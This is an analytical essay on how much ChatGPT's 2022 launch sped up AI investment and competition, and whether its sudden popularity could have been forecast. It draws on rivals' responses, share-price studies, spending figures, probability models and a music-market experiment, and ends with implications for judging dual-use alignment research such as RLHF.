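On 21 December The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Pichai had told groups in research, trust and safety, and other departments to help develop and launch AI products. He also called in the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019. They reviewed the company's AI strategy in several meetings and suggested ways to add chatbot features to the search engine, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* (2023). Google planned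 to show a search engine with chatbot features during 2023, along with about 20 other AI projects.

Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard giving a false answer, that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Google opened sign-ups for Bard in the United States and Britain on 21 March. On 20 April it merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had long worked separately and sometimes competed.

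The new products took longer than the announcements suggested. The merged laboratory's first Gemini model came out in December 2023, a year after the code red. Google made its main change to its search engine in 2024, when it added AI Overviews, a feature that summarises results in a few sentences.

### Microsoft, Meta, Baidu and Anthropic

Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023. The press put it at $10 billion, bringing Microsoft's total to about $13 billion. Negotiations had begun the previous summer, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted the deal, although its launch may have improved OpenAI's terms. Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot on 7 February, the day after Google announced Bard. Satya Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Microsoft had tested an earlier Bing chatbot in India since late 2020, and its senior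 staff had seen GPT-4 in August 2022, so it probably would have released a similar chatbot without ChatGPT, though perhaps not that week.

Meta had withdrawn Galactica two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. On 24 February 2023 it released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg said he was gathering the company's generative AI teams into one product group. Meta had been training LLaMA for some time, so the new group is better evidence of a reaction to ChatGPT than LLaMA is.

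Baidu, the Chinese search company, announced its chatbot Ernie Bot on 7 February. Robin Li, the chief executive, presented it on 16 March using recorded demonstrations, and Baidu's shares in Hong Kong fell by as much as 10% that day. Baidu opened the chatbot to the Chinese public at the end of August, after regulators approved it.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company said in March 2023 that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of deploying it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It gave up the chance to be first and began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic had therefore acted on a belief that releasing a strong chatbot would speed up progress, which supports the claim that people could foresee the direction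 of ChatGPT's effect.

### How surprised the rivals were

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT's methods were not particularly innovative and that Google, Meta and about half a dozen start-ups had similar technology. He thought Google and Meta had not released theirs because they had more to lose from systems that make things up. If executives at these companies had expected so many people to forgive the errors, fear for their reputation would have been a weaker reason to wait.

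Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, quotes Pichai saying in September 2025 that if ChatGPT had not come out first, Google would have released its own chatbot, probably "a few months down the line". He added that it still had many problems at the time. This account flatters Google, since it makes a three-year delay look like a matter of months, but Google did announce a chatbot ten weeks after ChatGPT. Brin was more critical, telling an audience at Stanford in December 2025 that Google had underinvested after inventing the transformer and had been too afraid to offer people chatbots, because chatbots say dumb things. The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai recalls Google's 'code red' moment as ChatGPT shook the company* retells a later interview in which Pichai recalled that Brin came back to sit with the engineers and work through the details of the models.

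Both men describe Google as having understood the technology but misjudged what the public would accept. OpenAI's staff also knew the models well and expected little. That two companies made the same mistake suggests that it did not come from OpenAI's culture. Google's mistake is harder to interpret, though, because it had a financial reason to hold back. An executive who expected chatbots to be hugely popular might still have delayed one that could damage an advertising business that brought in $208 billion a year.

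The threat to that business was slower to arrive than the code red implied. Google stood trial over its search monopoly from September to November 2023. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), its ruling on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that no witness at that trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines. Google had good reason to call such a witness, since evidence of a strong new competitor would have helped its defence. When the remedies hearing opened in April 2025, the first witness made generative AI a central issue. Even then, the court found that no rival had taken market share from Google and that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines. An executive testified that Google's searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since it introduced AI Overviews.

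OpenAI declared a code red of its own on 1 December 2025. Altman told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and said the company would delay other projects, including its advertising plans. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier to strong reviews, and Goldman puts Gemini's users at 650 million a month, against 800 million a week for ChatGPT. By then the two companies had been competing for three years, and each had rearranged its work because of the other.

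### The $10 billion estimate

Christiano took Habryka's $10 billion figure partly as a claim about OpenAI, and he doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised the company's valuation by that much, let alone investment in it. He thought much of the valuation came from GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E and Codex, a model that writes computer code. Habryka answered that he had meant the whole industry and expected most of the increase to be in Google's own spending. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI is separate from Habryka's figure and largely predates ChatGPT's launch.

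When Christiano asked how he had reached his estimate, Habryka gave his calculation in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and new organisations and the rest spent inside companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought this total might vary by about half from year to year, depending on the market and on which products took off, and that products accounted for about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. The $10 billion he attributed to ChatGPT was 8% to 20% of this amount, which he found reasonable for what was by far the biggest AI product in years. He said even 40% would not seem crazy, because a few products account for most of the effect and people tend to underestimate the largest.

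Another commenter thought the total was too high. If four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, paid salaries of $300,000 and spent twice as much on equipment as on salaries, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the large companies would spend about $50 billion between them. With Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups, the total would be $150 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be about 7% of that, a larger share than it would be of the higher total.

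Later figures allow a rough check on the part that went to start-ups. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI at about $103 billion in 2022 and $96 billion in 2023, close to Habryka's guess. Within those totals, funding for generative AI rose from about $3 billion to $25 billion, so ChatGPT's launch seems to have shifted money within AI rather than increased the total. But Habryka was concerned with money for more general and powerful systems, and by that standard his $10 billion is consistent with the $22 billion rise, which probably includes Microsoft's investment and certainly reflects GPT-4 as well.

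### Why the effects can exceed the variation

Christiano objected that such shares of credit for the variation in AI investment add up to far more than the total. He wrote that all the causes he had listed, which also included the surprising effectiveness of transformers and the way OpenAI had released GPT-3, must together account for 100% of the variation, not 100,000%.

The variance of a quantity is the average of its squared distances from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. When several independent causes act on a quantity, its variance is the sum of the variances due to each. Someone defending Habryka's estimate pointed out in a reply that effects do not add up this way.

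Suppose AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, and each cause adds or subtracts $10 billion, as if by a separate coin toss. The variance of the total is 100², or 10,000 in squared billions, and each cause contributes 10², or 100, so 100 such causes would account for all of it. Their effects add up to $1 trillion if one ignores the signs, ten times the standard deviation, but in most years the gains and losses largely cancel and leave investment within about $100 billion of its average.

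The correction makes Habryka's claim easier to defend than he had realised. If products cause a standard deviation of $50 billion to $125 billion, a $10 billion effect accounts for between 0.6% and 4% of the variance, much less than the 8% to 20% he had tried to justify. If the nine items on Christiano's list were independent causes worth $10 billion each, they would produce a standard deviation of $30 billion, because the square root of nine is three. That is below Habryka's range for the total. If each were worth $100 billion, the standard deviation would be $300 billion, which is above his range, so Christiano's objection is a good one against claims of that size.

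It still has some force against smaller ones, because the causes on his list are not independent. ChatGPT could not have existed without OpenAI or transformers, and effects cancel less often when their causes push in the same direction. The correction shows only that a $10 billion effect is possible, so the case for that number has to rest on what companies did.

Christiano had assumed a narrower definition of AI investment than Habryka was using. Once he realized this, he said he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%. He thought ChatGPT had also sped up AI in other ways.

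### From dollars to weeks

Christiano had suggested earlier that a better question was how much investment had moved forward in time, and by how far. He estimated that raising total investment by 2% to 5% would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks.

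Most of this gap comes from the two men's different estimates of how much each extra dollar would speed up progress. Habryka expected a good part of the $10 billion to go directly towards AGI, unlike most AI spending, and guessed that it would speed up progress three to five times as much per dollar as other AI spending. The table shows how much time this would save if the increase lasts one year and progress in that year is proportional to spending. A 5% increase then saves 5% of 52 weeks, or 2.6 weeks.

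| Assumption | Effective increase | Share of $200–500 billion | Weeks saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka's estimate | $10 billion | 2–5% | 1–2.6 |
| Habryka's estimate after he raised it by half | $15 billion | 3–7.5% | 1.6–3.9 |
| Each of the $10 billion counts three times | $30 billion | 6–15% | 3.1–7.8 |
| Each of the $10 billion counts five times | $50 billion | 10–25% | 5.2–13 |

Christiano's figures are lower than the table's because he allowed for diminishing returns, where doubling the money less than doubles the progress. If this halves the effect, the first row falls to between half a week and 1.3 weeks, close to his estimate for a single year. Habryka reached eight to 16 weeks by adding a small chance that ChatGPT had made a very large difference to the race between companies. He said he was very uncertain about the multiplier, which he had adjusted from an older guess that work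 on AGI speeds up progress ten times as much per dollar as work on applications.

Habryka said he was most worried about the number of companies trying to build AGI, which an estimate in weeks doesn't capture well. He thought that Google and Microsoft were less careful than the leading AI laboratories and that regulation would be much harder to pass once both were committed to AI. Another commenter expected it to become easier, if anything, because large companies often support rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow, and because a sudden wave of AI products might alarm the public into supporting regulation.

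### What share prices show

Economists have studied ChatGPT's launch using event studies, which look at how share prices moved in the days that followed. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, so a sudden change after an announcement indicates how much the news altered those expectations. The best-known of these studies is *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023).

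They started with a US government database that breaks occupations down into 19,265 tasks, and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT or tools built on it could halve the time each task takes. They then used public employee profiles to work out how many people each listed US company employed in exposed occupations. Finally, they sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and calculated the return from buying shares in the most exposed group while betting against the least exposed.

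In the two weeks after the launch, the most exposed companies did better by more than 0.4 percentage points a day, or about 4% over ten trading days. Eisfeldt and colleagues put the gain at 5% in a revised version of their paper. By 31 March 2023 it had passed 9%. Publishing and computing companies gained overall, while finance and transport companies lost. Within finance, though, the more exposed companies did much better than the rest.

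These are large movements for two weeks, so investors evidently learned something important. The movements do not measure how much investment in AI the launch added, and Eisfeldt and colleagues do not estimate it. A company whose clerks could work faster with a chatbot may become more valuable without spending anything on AI research. The method also compares companies with one another, so it misses any change that affected them all equally.

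The result is also hard to use as a measure of the effect of OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. Investors were responding to the discovery that language models could do this kind of work. Without ChatGPT, they would have learned the same thing from GPT-4 in March, in which case much of the 5% would have appeared a few months later. The 9% gain can't be attributed to ChatGPT alone, because it covers a period that includes GPT-4's release and the launches of Bing and Bard.

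Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 is a cleaner comparison in one respect, because it removed the product without changing what anyone knew about the technology. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) cites a study that found Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did worse during the ban than less exposed ones. This suggests that investors valued access to ChatGPT itself, although they may also have feared stricter rules to come. Other results in the review are weaker. Investors hardly reacted when companies mentioned ChatGPT in their official filings, and one study found significant returns only for companies that had already invested heavily in AI.

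*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) studies 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, using data from January 2024 to April 2026. It finds that companies whose shares had been most sensitive to AI did better than the least sensitive in the days around a release. The data begin too late to include ChatGPT. But if investors were still revising their expectations with each new model, ChatGPT was the first of many such surprises, and without it the later ones would have caused more of the change in expectations.

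Share prices don't measure investment. Alphabet's shareholders lost $100 billion, ten times Habryka's estimate, in a day over one wrong answer in an advertisement for Bard, but Google went on to spend more on AI.

### Spending through 2026

Capital expenditure, the large technology companies' spending on buildings and equipment, measures investment more directly. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $150 billion in 2022, by their own accounts, and about the same in 2023, so the total doesn't show any effect from ChatGPT in its first year. Amazon cut its spending by about $11 billion, mostly because it had built too many warehouses during the pandemic, while Microsoft raised its spending by about $10 billion. Some of Microsoft's increase probably came from commitments it had already made to OpenAI.

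Chip sales give an earlier signal, because companies order chips before they finish the data centres to hold them. On 24 May 2023 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, forecast revenue of $11 billion for the coming quarter, when analysts had expected about $7 billion. That $4 billion difference would come to $16 billion over a year. Analysts had already had almost six months to take ChatGPT into account, so the increase over what they would have forecast in November 2022 was larger still. $10 billion therefore looks low as an estimate of how much AI spending rose in the year after the launch. ChatGPT may not account for all of the rise, since GPT-4 had been out for ten weeks when Nvidia made its forecast.

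Spending by the four companies rose to about $230 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025. AI start-ups also raised far more than before. The judge in the Google case noted that OpenAI had recently raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. That single funding round was four times Habryka's estimate for the entire industry.

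ChatGPT did not cause all of this growth. Companies kept increasing their budgets because later models were better and customers paid for them, and they would have had the same reasons if the public had first met a good chatbot in 2023. A fixed sum is a poor way to describe the launch's effect, because the same head start adds more dollars each year as spending grows. If the launch only made the whole rise in spending happen two weeks earlier, then with spending growing by 77% a year, it would have added $16 billion in 2026. A head start of 104 days, the time between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, would have added $109 billion.

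### Whether GPT-4 sets a limit

Christiano thought GPT-4 would have woken the public up if ChatGPT had not. If the public and rival companies would have reacted to GPT-4 in the same way, ChatGPT brought their reaction forward by at most 104 days, the time between the two releases.

AI progress would have moved forward by less than that. Some of what it depends on, such as new ideas, trained researchers and chip factory capacity, does not arrive sooner just because investors get excited sooner. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks implies that 7% to 27% of the 15 weeks turned into faster progress. Habryka's eight weeks would require 54%, and his 16 weeks slightly more than 100%.

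The limit depends on whether OpenAI would have released GPT-4 on the same day and in much the same form without ChatGPT. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but OpenAI's researchers still had months of work to do on its reliability. Schulman told Patel that people at OpenAI forgot about the chat project for a while because they were so excited about GPT-4, and that the company later combined the data from its chat and instruction-following models to get the best of both. This work was under way before ChatGPT's release, so it would probably have improved GPT-4 even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. But OpenAI also learned from ChatGPT's users and built the systems to serve them, and without that experience it might have released GPT-4 later.

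Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 might also have been less accessible to the public. OpenAI released it to ChatGPT's paying subscribers and to developers on a waiting list. If OpenAI had sold it only to developers, the response might have been as modest as it was to InstructGPT, and the true limit would then be longer than 15 weeks.

A delay of between three months and a year seems more plausible than one of several years, because Microsoft or Google could have released a chatbot instead. Microsoft had GPT-4 and a search engine to put it in, and had been testing chatbots for two years. By Pichai's account, Google would have launched its own within months. Either company could have hesitated, as Google had done since 2020, but both had seen how good the technology had become.

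A limit on timing does not limit lasting effects. ChatGPT gave OpenAI a lead with the public that it might not otherwise have had. By its own count, OpenAI had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini and 3% for Claude. A different leader might have spent more or less, or been more or less careful, and there is no good way to tell which. Habryka's worry about the number of competitors also concerns a lasting change. New companies did enter, and a witness in the Google case testified that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and DeepSeek's model had reached the top ten within months of appearing. But GPT-4 would have attracted competitors too, so Habryka's argument for the full 16 weeks holds only if ChatGPT drew in companies that would otherwise have stayed out.

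## Whether the size could have been forecast

Habryka and Christiano made their estimates in early 2023, when both knew how quickly people had taken up ChatGPT. A safety researcher deciding in 2020 whether to work on RLHF would have needed such an estimate in advance, as would the OpenAI managers deciding in November 2022 how many servers to prepare. The managers' task was much easier because the product existed and people had tried it. If the managers could not have forecast its uptake to within a factor of ten, the researcher had little chance of doing so two years earlier.

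### Reasons to think nobody could have known

Three months after the launch, Jan Leike told Heaven that the team did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast. If they could not explain its popularity afterward, they could hardly have predicted it.

This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people can predict things they cannot explain. An insurer can use past records to forecast how many houses will burn down next year without knowing what causes any particular fire. OpenAI could have used records of earlier launches in the same way, provided its staff chose the right launches to compare.

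The record of earlier chatbots was discouraging. In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a free web page for people in the United States. It had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, and Meta had fine-tuned it for conversation without RLHF. Within days, users had got it to criticise Mark Zuckerberg and to repeat false claims about the 2020 presidential election. It never became popular, which was a reason to doubt, in November 2022, that a free chat page was all language models lacked.

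Galactica was a more recent warning. The Verge reports that its failure added to the team's worries as they debated whether to launch ChatGPT. Schulman told Heaven that their biggest concern was ChatGPT's tendency to make things up, the same fault Galactica had. OpenAI's limited tests suggested that ChatGPT was somewhat more factual than other models, which supported releasing it but didn't indicate that it would be a sensation.

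These failures justified a low estimate, but not the confidence with which OpenAI's staff dismissed a million users. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as the number of past successes plus one, divided by the number of past attempts plus two. If BlenderBot 3, Galactica, OpenAI's own demonstration at Microsoft's conference, Google's restricted LaMDA app and Microsoft's Bing trial in India count as five attempts, none of them a hit, the rule gives (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 14%. Only BlenderBot 3 and Galactica had been open to the general public, and Galactica was a tool for scientists, so the record held less evidence than a count of five suggests.

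The staff had also grown tired of the product, which explains why they were poor judges of it. Their fatigue doesn't show whether someone new to the product could have done better.

### Signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had already launched one successful consumer product in 2022. DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, went from 200 invited users in March to more than three million by 3 November, four weeks before ChatGPT came out. The company published the figures below in *DALL·E now available in beta*, *DALL·E now available without waitlist* and *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (all 2022).

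| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL·E | Users | Images a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Invited artists, researchers and other trusted people | 200 | Not published |
| April | Invited people | 1,000 new users a week | Not published |
| July | People invited from the waiting list | 1 million invitations over several weeks | Not published |
| Late September | Anyone who signed up | More than 1.5 million | More than 2 million |
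| 3 November | Anyone who signed up, and developers building on it | More than 3 million | More than 4 million |

At least a million people had joined DALL·E's waiting list by July, when OpenAI invited that many from it. They had asked for a product they had never used, within about three and a half months of OpenAI first showing it. After OpenAI dropped the waiting list, DALL·E gained about 1.5 million users in five weeks, or some 42,000 a day. At that rate it would have gained about 210,000 in five days. If the Slack poll was about ChatGPT's first week, most employees expected it to attract about as many people in that week as DALL·E was attracting in a day.

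Images per user stayed at about 1.3 a day while the number of users doubled, so the new users do not seem to have left after one visit. Other companies also found an audience for image generators. Kahn wrote in January 2023 that Midjourney, Stability AI and others had followed OpenAI with their own.

A careful forecaster would have given some weight to both DALL·E and InstructGPT as comparisons for ChatGPT. Someone at OpenAI could have objected that DALL·E was the wrong comparison because people can judge a picture at a glance and share it without explaining it, whereas they have to read a page of text. DALL·E had also had months of publicity by the autumn. InstructGPT was the closest thing OpenAI had to ChatGPT, and it had attracted little attention. But DALL·E, like ChatGPT, was free to try, aimed at the public and operated by typing a request into a box. InstructGPT shared only the last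 of these features.

Altman knew DALL·E's figures but did not draw this lesson. In StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), a transcript of a live event, he said he had expected a tenth of the response ChatGPT got. Most people had assumed that AI would take over creative work last, if ever, so he could see why DALL·E had surprised them. ChatGPT's reception confused him, because GPT-3 had been out for almost three years and he felt that the step from there to ChatGPT "should have been predictable". He wanted to work out why he had been "miscalibrated".

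He expected a mild reaction because he assumed that the public had kept up with language models, as he had. Christiano pointed out that most people had not. An inexpensive survey asking ordinary people what they thought a computer could write would have shown this before the launch.

OpenAI also had direct evidence that people liked talking to its models. In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) recalls that the company had watched developers use the playground, a web page for trying out its models, and knew they were "really enjoying talking to the model". He wrote this two years after the launch, and hindsight may have shaped his account. His 2023 interview offers some support. He said there that he had long believed people wanted to use language models through dialogue, and that OpenAI kept urging other companies to build a chat product but they wouldn't quite do it. A forecaster in his position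 would have seen users who enjoyed conversation and businesses that saw no money in it, and could reasonably have sided with either group.

The private trial was just as ambiguous, and Schulman and Fedus remembered it more favourably than Brockman did. The Verge reports that a tenth of testers used the chatbot every day, which the team only later came to see as a sign of staying power.

### Why a size is harder to forecast than a direction

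A product's uptake is roughly the number of people who hear about it, multiplied by the share of them who try it, multiplied by the share of those who stay. One can forecast that a change will increase uptake by knowing only that it raises one of these numbers without lowering the others. Suppose 5% of the people who hear about a chatbot try it, and better tuning raises the share who stay from 10% to 20%. The number of regular users doubles regardless of the audience's size, but the tuning adds 500 users if 100,000 people have heard of the chatbot and 500,000 if 100 million have. A critic could therefore be certain that RLHF would help sales without knowing whether the extra sales would matter.

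The direction of a change's commercial effect is uncertain only when the change helps in some ways and hurts in others. For example, tuning a chatbot to refuse more requests might reassure the company releasing it but drive some users away.

Errors in the three numbers multiply too. Suppose a forecaster at OpenAI had expected three million people to hear of ChatGPT, 5% of them to try it and 20% of those to stay. That comes to 30,000 users, the middle of the range in the Slack poll. It would be easy for each estimate to be too low by a factor of three. Nine million people would then hear of it, 15% would try it and 60% would stay, for a total of 810,000 users, 27 times the forecast.

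The forecaster would be unlucky to be wrong in the same direction every time, and probability theory gives a way to allow for this. Multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms, so it is convenient to measure the uncertainty there. Let a factor of three be one standard deviation of the logarithm for each number, which means that the true value has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of three of the estimate. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation for the total is

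σ = √(3 × (ln 3)²) ≈ 1.90.

In a normal distribution, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the median. Converted back from logarithms, that is a factor of e^(1.645 × 1.90), or about 23, either way, so the forecaster's 90% range is about 1,300 to 690,000 users. A few very large outcomes pull the mean up to about six times the median (a factor of e^(σ²/2)), or roughly 180,000 users. A million users is 33 times the median, or 1.84 standard deviations above it, and the probability of reaching at least that many is about 3%.

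The staff's guesses fit this distribution if each person was giving a most likely value, but their reaction to the suggestion of a million doesn't fit it if "wildly optimistic" meant that a million could be ruled out. The guesses were also suspiciously close together. Most were within a factor of five of one another, while the top of the range in the example is more than 500 times the bottom. The staff had seen the same disappointing launches, so their agreement was not a sign that any of them knew the answer.

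More testing would have left much of the uncertainty in place, because a larger trial could have settled how many people would stay but not how many would hear about the chatbot. If the share who stay were known exactly, the standard deviation in the example would fall from 1.90 to 1.55, and the 90% range would narrow from a factor of 23 to a factor of 13.

The example probably understates the chance of a million users because it assumes the three errors are independent. People who keep using a product tell their friends, and journalists write about products that are already popular, so a chatbot that exceeds expectations in one respect is likely to exceed them in the others. If the three errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would be 3.30 and the chance would rise to about 14%.

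### What an experiment with songs suggests

The best evidence on how predictable this sort of popularity is comes from an online music market often called Music Lab, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Salganik, Dodds and Watts built it to find out why hits are so much more successful than other songs yet so hard to pick in advance. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated each from one to five stars, and could then download it.

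The researchers assigned participants at random. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds", each of which saw only its own download counts, and every song started at zero in each world. They could therefore observe eight outcomes for each song among similar listeners, instead of the one outcome an ordinary release provides.

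They did this twice. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in random order for each participant. In the second, participants who could see the counts saw the songs in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices much harder to ignore.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than in the independent group, whose members chose without seeing the download counts. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both differences were larger in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Measured by share of downloads, success was hardest to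 predict for the best songs.

The researchers argue that knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the process itself. They add that the qualities of a hit will seem predictable in retrospect, because people who copy one another appear to have agreed about what is good. That is a reason to be careful with anyone, including Altman, who now finds ChatGPT's success obvious.

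The testers in OpenAI's private trial were much like the independent group, since they mostly used the chatbot on their own. After the launch, people could see what others were doing with it. Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots. Kahn's list of what people had tried within 24 hours includes debugging code, writing a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies and composing a script for *Seinfeld*. Newcomers who would not have known what to ask now had dozens of suggestions. Chance also played a part, because the launch coincided with NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, where The Verge reports that people were soon talking about nothing else.

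Music Lab is a limited guide to ChatGPT. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and press coverage add to it, so their results probably understate the effect. But they measured each song's share of the downloads, which could rise only if the other songs' share fell. ChatGPT gained its first million users by bringing in people who had not been using a similar chatbot, and the experiment does not measure how much a whole market might grow.

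Later experiments give some evidence of how long a lucky start lasts. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with a very different group of participants. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers reversed the true popularity of the songs and showed the false ranking to some of 12,207 participants. Most songs that people wrongly believed to be popular became popular. But the reversal did not last across the whole market, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run.

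ChatGPT looks more like one of those best songs than a lucky one, because it was still growing three years later and Google's Gemini had gained a huge audience too. So the demand for a good chatbot was large and lasting. Chance mainly affected how suddenly that demand appeared, and perhaps which company benefited. The number of users in the first week was therefore the worst thing to try to forecast. Someone estimating how many people would use AI assistants by 2025 would still have needed luck to get the number right, but would not have had to guess what would spread on Twitter.

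### Forecasts of demand since 2022

AI companies have continued to misjudge demand, even with years of their own sales records. In May 2026, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but that its revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualised basis (Fortune, 2026). He said this was why the company was short of computing power, a shortage that led it to partner with Elon Musk, a competitor.

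The annualised figures exaggerate the miss. A company that grows 80-fold in a year roughly triples its sales each quarter, while one that grows tenfold multiplies them by about 1.8. Anthropic therefore ended the quarter with about 1.7 times the sales it had planned for. If the same pace had lasted all year, its sales would have been eight times the plan.

VentureBeat quotes Amodei as saying that the company "tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year", which sounds like a central estimate. But in the longer remark reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* (2026), he said it had planned for anything from a little growth to tenfold growth. By that account, the result fell outside the whole range the company had prepared for, and its managers had made a version of the mistake in the Slack poll, despite having better data.

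OpenAI erred in the other direction, overestimating ChatGPT's growth. Palazzolo and Woo's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* reports that the company had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but internal figures showed ChatGPT only approaching that number in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) calls this the first real sign that even the leader in consumer AI was running into the limits of its own forecasts.

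In December 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, only a fifth short of OpenAI's goal. Closing the gap took another seven months because growth slowed from about 8.5% a month over the previous year to about 3%. At the earlier pace, it would have taken under three months.

These errors are much smaller than the typical miss in the Slack poll, which was a factor of 20 to 100. By 2025 both companies knew how many people had heard of their products and how many stayed, so most of their uncertainty was about the rate of growth. In November 2022, OpenAI had none of these measurements for a public chatbot. Their absence explains much of the original miss, and skill could not have fully made up for it.

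### A better forecast for November 2022

A better forecast would have given a range and taken into account DALL·E as well as the earlier chatbots. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 70% chance that ChatGPT would do about as well as the staff expected, with a median of 30,000 users in five days, and a 30% chance that it would resemble DALL·E, with a median of 200,000. The table uses the same standard deviation as before, 1.90, for both cases.

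| Forecast for the first five days | Median | Chance of more than 100,000 users | Chance of more than 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT does about as well as the staff expected | 30,000 | 26% | 3% |
| ChatGPT resembles DALL·E | 200,000 | 64% | 20% |
| The two combined, weighted 70 to 30 | About 50,000 | 38% | 8% |

The combined median is at the top of the range in the Slack poll, so this forecaster's single best guess would not have looked much better than the staff's. The difference is in the other two columns. OpenAI had prepared servers for 100,000 users, and the forecaster would have told its managers that there was more than a one in three chance of exceeding that number. They could then have installed the faster code they already had, even if they could not have bought more chips.

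Anyone who chooses these weights today knows the outcome and may be inclined to give DALL·E too much weight. Assuming only a 10% chance that ChatGPT would resemble DALL·E lowers the chance of a million users to about 5%, and assuming an even chance raises it to about 12%. These probabilities are too low to count as predicting the outcome, but they are high enough that it could not be ruled out. If one forecaster had put the probability at 8% and another at 0.1%, the outcome would favour the first by 80 to one.

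The staff could also have forecast how people would react to a chatbot separately from when they would react. Many at OpenAI expected the excitement to come with GPT-4 a few months later. They could have predicted that the public would probably be astonished by spring 2023, with a modest chance that ChatGPT would cause the reaction first. That forecast would have fit what they believed and been largely right. Altman gives a similar account in *Reflections*, writing that the company always knew "abstractly" that a tipping point would come but did not know what would cause it.

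OpenAI could also have planned to revise the forecast quickly. MediaPost's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Shares ChatGPT 'A-ha' Moments* quotes Altman as saying that it was clear by two o'clock on launch day that something big was about to happen, although not how big. Fedus told The Verge that he realised it the next day. OpenAI learned more about how many people would use ChatGPT from a few hours of public use than from months of private testing.

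OpenAI might have learned some of this before the launch by putting up a sign-up page for a chatbot in October 2022, which would have cost almost nothing. It had already learned from DALL·E's waiting list that a million people wanted that product before it had to serve them. The chatbot count would have been too low, because it would have missed everyone who came only after seeing a friend's screenshots, but even 200,000 names would have ended the argument on Slack. A researcher deciding in 2020 whether to work on RLHF could not have run such a test, because there was no product to sign up for.

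## What the miss implies for judging dual-use risk in advance

Anyone deciding whether to fund, publish or share safety research has to weigh, as RLHF's developers did, a benefit to safety against a possible speeding up of AI before either has happened. ChatGPT's reception suggests estimating the direction of the effect, its size, and how soon others would have done the same work separately, because people were better at some of these than others. Critch got the direction right in writing two years early, but nobody is known to have got the size right. Habryka and Christiano disagreed even afterwards about how soon others would have done the work.

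In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner suggests asking "Would other people like to use this too?" and how they would use it for purposes unrelated to alignment. He calls RLHF the poster child for the first question. Most alignment work with direct applications would also get a yes, since he regards alignment as a type of capability. The questions therefore do little to separate good projects from bad ones.

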